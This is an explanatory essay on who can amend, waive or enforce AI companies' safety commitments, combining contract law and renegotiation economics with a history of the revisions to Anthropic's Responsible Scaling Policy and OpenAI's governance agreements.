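# Who can waive and who can enforce AI companies' safety commitments

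## What makes a company's promise about its own conduct binding?

A safety commitment is a promise by an AI company to limit what it builds or releases. Companies have made these promises in many kinds of document. For example, a developer might promise not to release a new model until an outside auditor has tested and passed it. If the audit runs late and a rival is about to launch, whether the developer keeps its promise depends partly on non-legal factors, such as the character of the people in charge. Much also depends on who can legally change the promise and who can sue if the developer breaks it.

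Suppose a developer's contract with an investor says that an outside auditor must pass each model before release, and the auditor has found a problem that will take three months to fix. If the developer releases the model anyway while that term stands, it breaches the contract. An amendment changes the text through whatever procedure governs it. If the contract lets the developer's board revise the release rules, the board can delete the word "outside", and the developer can then release the model without a breach once its own staff have passed it. A waiver leaves the text unchanged, but the investor, who holds the right to enforce the audit term, agrees not to enforce it, perhaps for this model only. In a renegotiation, the developer and the investor make a later agreement that replaces or drops the audit term, which they will tend to do when both prefer the new bargain.

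Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. If a resident of the developer's city sues over the unaudited release, the judge will decide whether the resident has standing before considering the missing audit. Because the resident never signed the contract, the judge will ordinarily dismiss the suit, even if the developer clearly breached it.

Protection against breach therefore differs from protection against amendment. Deterring a breach requires someone with standing to sue, a motive to do so and enough information to notice the breach. None of this helps once the company has properly amended the text, because the conduct is no longer a breach. Even a text that nobody can amend does little good if nobody has standing to sue when the company ignores it.

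Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has both breached and amended its own safety policy, on a very small scale. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the dangerous capabilities it looks for and the safeguards they call for. The first version required tests every three months. On its page of updates to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that it finished one round three days late, which was a breach. In the same update, of October 2024, it lengthened the interval to six months, under which the same three-day delay would not have been a breach. Anthropic explained that the short interval led to rushed, poorer tests, and it judged the risk from the lapse minimal. The explanation is plausible and the delay was short, but the company itself found the breach, judged how serious it was and wrote the new rule, and nobody outside had a right to stop it at any of these steps.

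### Why a company would bind itself

A company may want to bind itself because it expects later pressure to act against its present judgment. For example, a developer may think an audit is worth a three-month delay, but foresee that the delay will seem too long once the model is finished and investors are impatient. If it trusts its present judgment more, it has a reason to put the decision partly out of its own reach. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the company's published safety goals as a "forcing function" for work that can conflict with immediate commercial priorities. It adds that the goals are not hard commitments, so only the prospect of embarrassment holds the company to them. Anthropic sought a firmer commitment through its corporate structure. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term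 Benefit Trust*, the aim was a legal architecture that could commit the company to safety while still allowing profits for investors.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he called the delay of at least six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic chose this delay without an incident to prompt it, so a company can evidently restrain itself when it wants to. It is harder to know what a company would do once it no longer wanted to. Amodei asked for legislation that would let regulators block a release, or even training inside the company, whether or not the company agreed.

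### The companies and the people who control them

In an ordinary company, the stockholders supply money and elect a board of directors, and the board appoints the chief executive and is responsible for the largest decisions. The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita argues that nobody in this arrangement can effectively enforce a social purpose, because a board can proclaim one but no mechanism makes the board pursue it, and investors push against it. In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and failed, which Tallarita takes as a sign of how hard investors can push.

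OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted unusual structures to resist that push. Each is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit, a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct affects. This form does more to give directors discretion than to give outsiders a remedy. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that it lets directors weigh public interests against stockholder value but doesn't make them directly accountable for doing so. Each company therefore added another structure on top of the corporate form.

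In October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation still controls (Fortune, 2025). The foundation's board appoints OpenAI Group's directors.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, describes how a trust and the company's founders share control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors can therefore own much of Anthropic and still be unable to outvote the founders.

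### Promises in the form "if, then"

Most published safety policies grew out of one template, which a primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, calls the if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development until they are. In the primer's example, the capability, or tripwire, is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Once a model reaches the tripwire, the developer may offer it only in ways that keep even a determined user from extracting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model comes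 near the tripwire.

The rule is attractive because people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can still agree on it. It requires safeguards soon if those models arrive soon, and little beyond testing if they arrive late or never. OpenAI's early version graded models' risk from low to critical. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and would keep developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's early version named the dangerous capabilities but left safeguards to be chosen case by case.

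An if-then promise can also have no effect, even if the company neither breaches nor amends it, because someone has to decide whether the condition has been met. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks because it had separately promised one. The promised response may also be undefined. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI's policy left the safeguards for "critical" models to a future update. OpenAI then classed its model Astra as critical in cyber capabilities before it had written those safeguards. The group objects that OpenAI was improvising safeguards when they were already needed.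 An outside auditor with a defined test would remove some of this discretion, but someone would still have to define the test.

### Where companies put their promises

The easiest place to put the audit promise could be a published policy. Anthropic calls its policy a voluntary framework and a living document. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust. A February 2026 rewrite made the firmest promises to delay depend on what competitors do. Outside review under the policy is weaker than the audit in the example. Reviewers publish their criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports, but they do not pass or fail a model, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether to go ahead. A statute can give some policies more legal force. OpenAI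 publishes a second, narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with laws including California's SB 53, and Not For Private Gain notes that a failure to follow it exposes the company to penalties.

When a company makes a pledge to governments, more people are watching whether it keeps its word, but none of them can necessarily sue if it doesn't. According to the Carnegie Endowment, sixteen companies announced that they intended to have if-then frameworks by the 2025 AI Action Summit in France. A company that missed the date would have had to explain itself but would have faced little other consequence.

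A corporate charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding document that a company files with the state, and it binds the directors. (The "OpenAI Charter" is a separate public statement of principles.) OpenAI Group's charter contains an unusually strong term that requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The term is among the representations in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Attorney General made this agreement with OpenAI's nonprofit as a condition of not opposing the restructuring. Under the same agreement, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend the article that states its mission.

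A trust influences a company's conduct indirectly, by choosing its directors. Anthropic's trustees can elect directors who would insist on an audit, but that power does not itself forbid an unaudited release. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust.

A promise made by contract at least has a counterparty. OpenAI's clearest example is a contract with its nonprofit parent, in which the company agreed to give the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee an effective right of approval over its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had formally requested a delay of models on two occasions and that nobody pushed back. But according to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who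 did not also sit on the company's board. If the nonprofit sued the company over an unapproved release, nearly the same people would be directing both sides.

When a company makes an agreement with a state official, it does not control the other party. OpenAI's memorandum with California's Attorney General confirms that the safety committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The nonprofit must also give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the company's mission. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms, and Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant governance changes among them. Notice gives an official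 time to object to a change but not the power to veto it.

The table gives short answers to the two questions for one example of each form. The arguments for those answers come later.

| Form | Example | Who can change it | Who can sue over a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Trust | Nobody under the policy itself; state officials where a statute applies |
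| Pledge to governments | Sixteen companies' pledge to adopt safety frameworks | Each company, for itself | Nobody |
| Corporate charter | OpenAI Group's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues | The company's board and stockholders; the nonprofit must approve changes to the stated mission | Stockholders, on conditions; perhaps the California Attorney General, through the memorandum |
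| Trust | The Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to elect most of Anthropic's board | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The Trust, if the company denies it its vote; who can sue the trustees is less clear |
| Contract | OpenAI Group's agreement to give the nonprofit's safety committee a right of approval | The company and the nonprofit, who must send material amendments to the California Attorney General | The nonprofit |
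| Agreement with a state official | OpenAI's memorandum with California | The Attorney General and the nonprofit, by agreement | The Attorney General or the nonprofit |

Whoever has the right to enforce a promise can ordinarily also let the company out of it. In the last two rows, the same names appear in both columns. The nonprofit could sue OpenAI Group for releasing a model without the committee's approval, but it could also agree with OpenAI Group that no approval was needed. The Attorney General can take OpenAI to court over the memorandum or sign a document that ends it.

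## Why can the parties to a commitment agree to drop it?

OpenAI's nonprofit can release OpenAI Group from the approval requirement because ordinary contract law lets people who make a contract cancel it with a later one, even if the first contract forbids changes. Benjamin Cardozo gave this rule its best-known wording in the New York Court of Appeals' *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919).

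A company had sent an employee, Alfred Beatty, to the Yukon to investigate mining claims that it had an option to buy. His contract barred him from taking an interest in any similar business. It also barred any waiver or amendment that the parties had not put in writing and signed. Beatty bought a share in some related claims. The company's president and general manager agreed to this, but nobody wrote the agreement down. The company later claimed his profits, arguing that its spoken consent didn't count. Cardozo held that it did, because the clause against unwritten changes "may be changed like any other". Beatty kept his share of the profits, which included $27,300 in cash.

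English law is stricter about form. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), a company that rented offices in London had fallen more than £12,000 behind, and an employee of the landlord had agreed by telephone to let it pay later. Their contract required any change to be in writing and signed, so the court held the telephone agreement invalid. Lord Briggs, who reached the same result on narrower grounds, noted that nobody doubts the parties can remove such a clause in writing. Both courts accept that the parties can change their contract, though they disagree about whether a conversation is enough. If a developer and an investor wrote that their audit term could never be amended, they could still drop both the audit and the ban on amendment by signing a new agreement.

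Lord Briggs also explained that such a clause binds the parties for as long as one of them wants it to. The strength of a contractual promise therefore depends on whether someone whose consent the parties need to drop it will still want it kept when the time comes to perform. A requirement in a statute, by contrast, can be lifted only by the legislature.

### When the parties' interests change

People often agree to terms they will later want to drop. Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, give the example of a teacher who announces a test for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everyone would be happier to cancel the test, even though the teacher did not lie and has learned nothing new. Pupils who foresee this may not study on Monday. New information can also make people want to drop a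 term. A firm that insured itself against a bad year, for example, has less use for the policy once it knows the year is good.

A developer's audit promise can have the same problem. The promise may help the developer recruit staff, win customers or persuade a legislature that no new law is needed. Once the developer has the staff and customers and the legislature has turned to other matters, keeping the promise mostly means a three-month delay.

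A renegotiation-proof term is one that no group with the power to change it would gain from changing when the time comes to perform. To put this formally, let *c* be the contract in force, let *h* be everything that has happened and become known by then, and let *N* be a group whose joint consent is enough to change the contract. Write *u*ᵢ(*c*, *h*) for what member *i* of the group expects to get if the contract stays as it is. The contract is renegotiation-proof if, for every *h* that could arise, there is no feasible alternative *c′* such that

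*u*ᵢ(*c′*, *h*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*c*, *h*) for every member *i* of *N*, with a strict gain for at least one.

The alternative *c′* can include payments between members, so a member who would otherwise lose from the change can support it if the others pay enough. If more than one group could change the contract, the condition has to hold for each group. The definition does not include people outside these groups, however much the contract matters to them.

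Economists usually study only contracts that the parties will never have a reason to rewrite, and *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) is one of the papers that work out what follows from this restriction. If an employer offers a contract that both sides expect to replace with a better one next month, the employer could have offered the better one today. The replacement would not need rewriting in turn, because if a third contract could improve on it, the employer would have proposed that one instead. So anything the employer can achieve with a contract it later rewrites, it can also achieve with one it never has a reason to rewrite.

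If a contract can cover every contingency, the freedom to renegotiate it can therefore only hurt the parties, judged from when they sign. Dewatripont and Maskin stress this point. Each renegotiation leaves both sides better off when it happens, but the prospect of it does harm earlier. The pupils don't study, the customers don't believe the promise, and the parties lose whatever the promise would have gained them.

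### The price of consent

Suppose that releasing a model three months early, without the audit, would gain a developer and its investors $100 million between them and cost outsiders $300 million. Early release would be a net loss of $200 million, but whether it happens depends on who has the right to enforce the audit term.

Suppose the holder is an investor who is owed a penalty of 150 if the developer releases early, and whose stake in the company is too small for it to care about the release itself. The developer won't release early without the investor's consent, because it would gain 100 and pay 150. But the investor collects nothing if the developer waits for the audit, so it accepts when the developer offers 30 for a waiver. The developer and the other investors keep the remaining 70. Raising the penalty to 1,500 would not prevent this, because the investor would still collect nothing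 if the developer complied.

Now suppose the holder is an insurer that has agreed to cover some of the damage the model might cause, and that expects to pay out an extra 60 if the developer skips the audit. This 60 is the insurer's performance interest, which is what it loses if the promised conduct does not happen, apart from any penalty it would collect. The insurer will refuse any offer below 60, and the others will pay up to 100. At a price of 80, each side gains 20, so they make the deal, and the outsiders still lose 300 after any insurance payments.

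An insurer that expected to lose 150 from early release would refuse, because it would need at least 150 for its consent and early release is worth only 100 to everyone who might pay.

The general condition follows from the same comparison. Suppose that *n* holders must all consent, that holder *i* has a performance interest of *L*ᵢ, and that the others would jointly gain *G* from a waiver. Holder *i* accepts a payment *p*ᵢ only if it is at least *L*ᵢ. The others will pay only if the payments add up to no more than *G*. Payments that satisfy everyone exist exactly when the *L*ᵢ add up to no more than *G*. Under free bargaining, then, the term survives only if

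*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ > *G*.

The condition does not include the outsiders' harm of 300. If the outsiders held the right, the term would survive, because 300 is more than 100. In this example, holders would refuse to sell even if they bore only slightly more than a third of the harm.

Performance interests add up only if every holder must consent. Two insurers who would each lose 60 can together block a release that either one alone would have allowed, because the developer would have to pay both. If the developer needs only one insurer's consent, it can pay that one and ignore the other. A performance interest can also be negative. An investor with a large stake in the developer may gain 40 from early release and would then consent without payment, so giving such investors more enforcement rights would do little to protect the audit.

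The developer's gain can also grow after everyone has signed. If a rival is about to launch, early release might be worth 200 instead of 100, and an insurer who would lose 150 has a reason to waive the commitment for, say, 175. A term that is renegotiation-proof when it is signed may therefore fail under the pressure it was written to resist. To prevent this, the insurer's loss has to exceed the developer's gain in every situation that might arise.

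The calculation also assumes that the developer cannot profitably ignore the holder. If a court would award only 50 in damages for an unaudited release, the developer could breach the contract, pay the 50 and keep the other 50 of its gain without the holder's consent. A holder with a large performance interest therefore needs a strong remedy, such as an order that stops the release or damages larger than the gain.

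### Promises meant to influence someone else

A safety commitment is often an agreement among insiders that they want outsiders to believe. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studied an agreement of this kind, in which an established firm tries to keep a rival out of its market by signing a contract that promises its workers high severance pay. The contract makes layoffs expensive, so the firm would keep its workers and go on producing a great deal even if a rival entered. A rival that believes this stays out because entry would be unprofitable.

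But suppose the rival enters anyway and cannot easily leave. The firm and its workers then have no one left to deter. The firm would earn more by producing less, and it could share the extra money with the workers in return for their giving up the severance terms. Dewatripont assumes that the firm and workers cannot commit in advance to refuse such a deal. If neither side has private information, he finds, the contract does not deter the rival, because the rival can work out that it will not last. An AI developer's audit contract has roughly the same structure, except that it should protect outsiders rather than deter them.

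Hart and Tirole (1988), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, consider a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. Suppose a keen buyer would pay 10 and a reluctant one 4. A seller who thinks the buyer is probably keen would like to promise never to sell below 10. But if the buyer refuses to pay 10, the seller concludes that the buyer is reluctant, and both would gain by dropping the promise and trading at 4. A keen buyer who foresees this may hold out for the lower price. In their model, the two can sign a long-term contract but cannot rule out renegotiating it. The outcome under the best such contract closely resembles the outcome when the seller cannot commit at all.

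In both models the promise fails after someone has entered or refused to buy. Fudenberg and Tirole studied a promise that becomes pointless once someone has done the work. A worker chooses how hard to try, which the employer cannot observe, and the result arrives later. Suppose the worker earns a bonus of 100 if a project succeeds, which has an 80% chance if the worker tries hard and a 30% chance otherwise. After the work but before the result, a hard worker's bonus is worth 80 on average. A worker who dislikes risk would trade it for a certain 70, and the employer would save 10 on average. But a worker who expects to be offered a certain 70 has no reason to try hard.

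Fudenberg and Tirole conclude that the employer cannot get high effort with certainty. The worker sometimes slacks, and the employer leaves the bonus in place because it doesn't know whether he has. With these numbers, offering everyone a certain 70 saves the employer 10 on a hard worker but loses 40 on a slacker, whose bonus was worth only 30. If the chance of slacking is above one in five, the employer does better not to make the offer. In their 1988 working paper, Fudenberg and Tirole add that, for many common ways of describing the worker's attitude to risk, the employer pays for a given pattern of effort just as it would if renegotiation were impossible, but it can no longer obtain some patterns, including reliably high effort. They expect the problem to matter most when consequences take years to appear, because the parties then have years in which to renegotiate. The harms from an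 AI model may well take years to appear.

Each of these promises would also need an audience that knew about it. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can commit its parties if nobody else can see it. For example, a company might secretly promise its negotiator a bonus for rejecting any offer under 50. The other side cannot see the bonus, so it has no reason to offer more. Katz finds that a hidden contract fails as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of motivating the negotiator, and if the negotiator and the company have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thinks these assumptions typically fail. When they do, terms the company wrote only to motivate the negotiator or share risk may also commit the negotiator against others.

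Waivers can also be kept secret. A developer could publish its audit contract and sign a private letter the next day waiving the audit. Because outsiders would never see the letter, being able to read the contract gives them little more reason to rely on the audit. Anyone who wants outsiders to believe such a contract should therefore require the parties to publish waivers and amendments too.

### What can keep a term in force

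The survival condition assumes that everyone knows what everyone else stands to gain or lose. Suppose the insurer's loss from early release is either 20 or 90, with equal probability, and only the insurer knows which. The developer would gain 100 and makes one final offer. If it offers 90, the insurer accepts in either case and the developer keeps 10. If it offers 20, the insurer accepts only if its loss is 20, so the developer keeps 80 half the time, or 40 on average. The developer therefore offers 20. When the insurer's loss is 90, it refuses and the audit goes ahead, although both sides would have been better off with a payment of 95.

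Dewatripont found a similar effect in his model of the firm and its workers. If one side has private information, the firm may keep producing more than it would like after the rival enters, so the contract can still deter the rival. For instance, workers who cannot see the firm's accounts have reason to doubt a request to give up their severance pay. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) shows more generally which contracts with third parties remain renegotiation-proof when the players have private information.

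But private information can also make a waiver too cheap. A developer usually knows more than anyone else about its own model, and may know that the model is more dangerous than the insurer believes. If the insurer expects to lose 60 but would really lose 150, it will sell its consent for 80. The audit that the developer is asking to skip might have corrected this mistake. The survival condition therefore depends on what the holders believe they will lose.

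A waiver is harder to arrange when the right is divided among many holders who must all agree. Suppose a thousand policyholders each lose 0.06 from early release, or 60 in total. Without bargaining costs, the developer could compensate them all and have 40 left. If finding and negotiating with each one costs 0.05, the total is 50, which is more than the 40 left over, so the deal is no longer worthwhile. Any policyholder could also refuse to sign unless paid a large part of the 40.

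Majority voting removes most of this protection. Suppose the thousand policyholders would each lose 0.15, or 150 in total, which should be enough to block the release. If a majority can bind the rest, the developer needs only 501 votes and can buy them for about 75, leaving the other 499 policyholders with a loss and no payment. The developer might pay even less, because a policyholder who expects the motion to pass anyway gives up little by selling a vote. When a commitment has many holders, the voting rule can matter more than the size of their losses.

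Dewatripont and Maskin describe a related effect in bank lending. A bad project needs a dollar in each of two years and then returns, say, $1.50, so nobody should start it. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50, so a lender with money to spare will finish the project even if it threatened beforehand not to. If the lender has run out of money, the borrower must find another lender, who knows less about the project. The first lender can use its better information to take part of the gain, which makes the second less likely to lend. Spreading credit over several lenders therefore makes the threat not to finish a bad project more credible, but it also discourages good projects that are slow to pay off.

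The reasoning so far depends on the developer being able to pay for consent. If the insurer could not accept payment, it would refuse to waive even when its loss was 60 and the others' gain was 100. An attorney general, for example, cannot lawfully take a share of a developer's profits in return for a waiver. A ban on payment is less likely to prevent a waiver when the holder has no performance interest. The investor with the penalty clause loses nothing by waiving it, and might do so as a favour to a company whose goodwill it values. A holder who cannot accept 80 in cash may also accept something other than money, such as better terms in another contract or a concession in an unrelated dispute.

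The parties might try to protect the term by making it expensive to change. For example, they could promise to pay 500 to a charity if they ever renegotiate. But the parties can bribe the charity unless it is incorruptible, as Dewatripont and Maskin point out. Like the investor with the penalty clause, the charity receives nothing if the parties keep their original agreement, so it gains by accepting 10 and letting them change it. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a reputation for incorruptibility could therefore be valuable, and that a market might develop for third parties who have one. An incorruptible third party is, in effect, one that would lose more by selling its consent than the others could offer. It is hard to identify such a third party in advance, and to be sure of whoever later takes its place.

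Irreversible acts often cause renegotiation, as when pupils have studied or a rival has entered the market, but they can also make a promise impossible for the parties to undo. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments*, a paper on debt and competition, contrasts contracts with investment in plant and equipment. Firms can undo a contract as soon as they all prefer to, while a factory remains standing whatever they agree. A developer that deletes a model it considers too dangerous has made a commitment like the factory, at least until it trains another. Rigidity also helps in one version of Dewatripont and Maskin's insurance model, where a firm that cannot adjust its workforce in the second year can keep to the plan it would otherwise have renegotiated. The same rigidity can do harm if something unexpected happens later.

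Releasing a model can be irreversible, especially if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A holder who wants the audit must therefore refuse a waiver for the whole three months, because the developer needs one on only a single day. If the holder changes its mind a week after granting the waiver, copies will still be in circulation.

### Is bargaining ever this smooth?

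Negotiations take time and money, and people sometimes fail to reach deals that would benefit them all. Anderlini and Felli, in *Costly Coasian Contracts*, show that this can happen even when the costs are smaller than the gain. Suppose that the developer and the insurer could share a gain of 40, but the developer must first spend 25 on lawyers and analysis, and the insurer 5. The total cost is 30, so the deal is worth making. But if the developer expects to receive only half of the gain, it will not spend 25 to get 20. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart argue that ideas of fairness can also prevent deals, because parties who feel bound to bargain fairly may hold back from using their outside options and then sometimes fail to trade when they should.

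It also matters who proposes the change. According to Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, Fudenberg and Tirole's result holds when the employer proposes the new contract. Later work by Ma and by Matthews found that, with one round of renegotiation, the original contract survives if the worker proposes the change. An employer may take a request for a guaranteed wage as a sign that the worker has slacked. Similarly, if a developer asks to skip an audit, the insurer might wonder what the developer expects the auditor to find, and ask for much more than 60.

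Evidence that the models describe real contracts is also modest. Fudenberg and Tirole's theory predicts that executives who have made long-term decisions will have some choice over how risky their pay is. As support, they note that 83 of the 100 largest American corporations had stock option plans in 1980, while only 14 had plans that restricted the sale of shares. They call the fit a casual impression, and companies might have preferred options for many other reasons.

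The objection is right that the survival condition cannot predict every waiver. Some terms last because nobody manages to arrange a deal to end them. The cost of bargaining works like an additional performance interest. If bargaining costs 50, an insurer who would lose 60 is as hard to buy out as one who would lose 110 and could bargain for free. But this protection is weakest where a safety commitment most needs it. Lawyers' fees do not grow much when the gain from early release rises from 100 to 1,000. A developer and its main investors are also few and talk regularly, so they should find it easier than most people to agree. And bargaining costs are unrelated to the harm to outsiders, so they may block a harmless waiver and allow a dangerous one.

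Going to court also costs money, which makes the audit term harder to enforce. Suppose the developer finds negotiation too expensive and simply releases the model without an audit. The insurer expects to lose 60 and has an even chance of recovering that amount in court. A lawsuit would cost 35 and win 30 on average, so the insurer does not sue. The audit term is still in the contract, and nobody has signed a waiver or an amendment.

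## What happened when AI companies rewrote their safety policies?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but did not need anyone's consent. Other companies have loosened a requirement, or kept the option to, without changing their policies' text. OpenAI wrote an exception into its policy in advance, and xAI, which develops the Grok models, reportedly interpreted one of its own limits narrowly.

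### The promise to pause

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are not yet likely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. At each level, Anthropic had to take one set of measures, mainly to prevent theft, before it could train or store a model, and another before anyone could use it. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build models faster than it could meet these requirements. It defined scaling to include better algorithms as well as more computing power,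 so it could not get around a pause by improving its training methods on the same chips.

Anthropic also described how a pause would start. It would test a model each time the model's effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, had grown fourfold. It intended the tests to trigger a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level. If a test triggered a warning before the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could resume if the test had been set too conservatively, but only after designing new tests and updating the policy. Otherwise it would wait until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the dangerous level,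 Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior executives would consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic's policy did not allow it to loosen its restrictions just because a competitor had a better product and weaker safeguards. It measured the danger a model added against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, and it wrote that even if those models posed a catastrophic risk, that would not make it acceptable for its own to do so. The one exception was an extreme emergency that AI could help to stop, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe. Anthropic might then loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments and explaining its decision publicly as far as possible.

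The board could already amend the policy in 2023, but Anthropic said it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting a test. It also gave outsiders reason to think the pause was central. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, said that the company was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the pause was perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic called the policy a formal directive of its board. It advised other developers to make their staff expect a missed safety deadline to delay training and product launches.

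### Changes before version 3.0

Version 2.0 widened the exception for rivals in October 2024. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. Anthropic no longer needed an extreme emergency to use the exception. It might now lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

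Williams and Freund call this an escape clause and conclude that it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. It was easy to miss because Anthropic put it in a footnote in version 2.2, attached to the sentence about who approves changes. The executive summary also did not mention rivals. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

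Other amendments were narrower. In the October 2024 update, Anthropic admitted to three lapses besides the late tests. It had replaced some placeholder test tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage might have required it to do. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. The new version resolved the ambiguity and dropped the requirement for a fixed-size buffer. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before developing models at the current one. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

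In May 2025, the same month it put its level 3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that handle a model's weights, or can request access. It explained that the weapons threat it had in mind involved many people getting an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft. That may well be right, but because Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the month it first had to meet it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was correcting the standard or relaxing it to make compliance easier.

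### What Anthropic removed and added in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the industry as a whole. Anthropic removed its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable and to pause if it could not. It also moved some demanding safeguards to the recommendations, including security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model's weights, and said it could not commit to those recommendations on its own. It kept a commitment to maintain at least its level 3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

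They also point out that under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

| Version | When Anthropic committed to pause or delay | What rivals' conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it could not meet the requirements for a model's safety level | Looser restrictions, but only in an extreme emergency such as reckless scaling by a rogue state |
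| 2.2 (May 2025) | When a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed level 3 security, and that security was not in place | Lower safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | For models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, if Anthropic had a clear lead or if all competitors with such models had strong safeguards | No commitment to delay outside those two situations |

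The new starting point matters most when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing. Suppose it has a model that could automate AI research, and it cannot tell whether its nearest rival is two months behind or a year. Under version 2.2, it would have had to keep its required safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was about to pass the threshold without them. Under version 3.0, it commits to delay because of its lead only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so that commitment would not apply here. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these situations apply.

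Anthropic added several reporting requirements to its policy. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and grades its own progress towards them. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The report must be reviewed by an outside party if Anthropic's models are capable enough to automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version.

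One addition gave the trustees more power. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Under version 2.2, the board only had to consult the trustees before lowering safeguards for that reason. But the new approval right is part of the policy, so the board could remove it without the trustees' consent.

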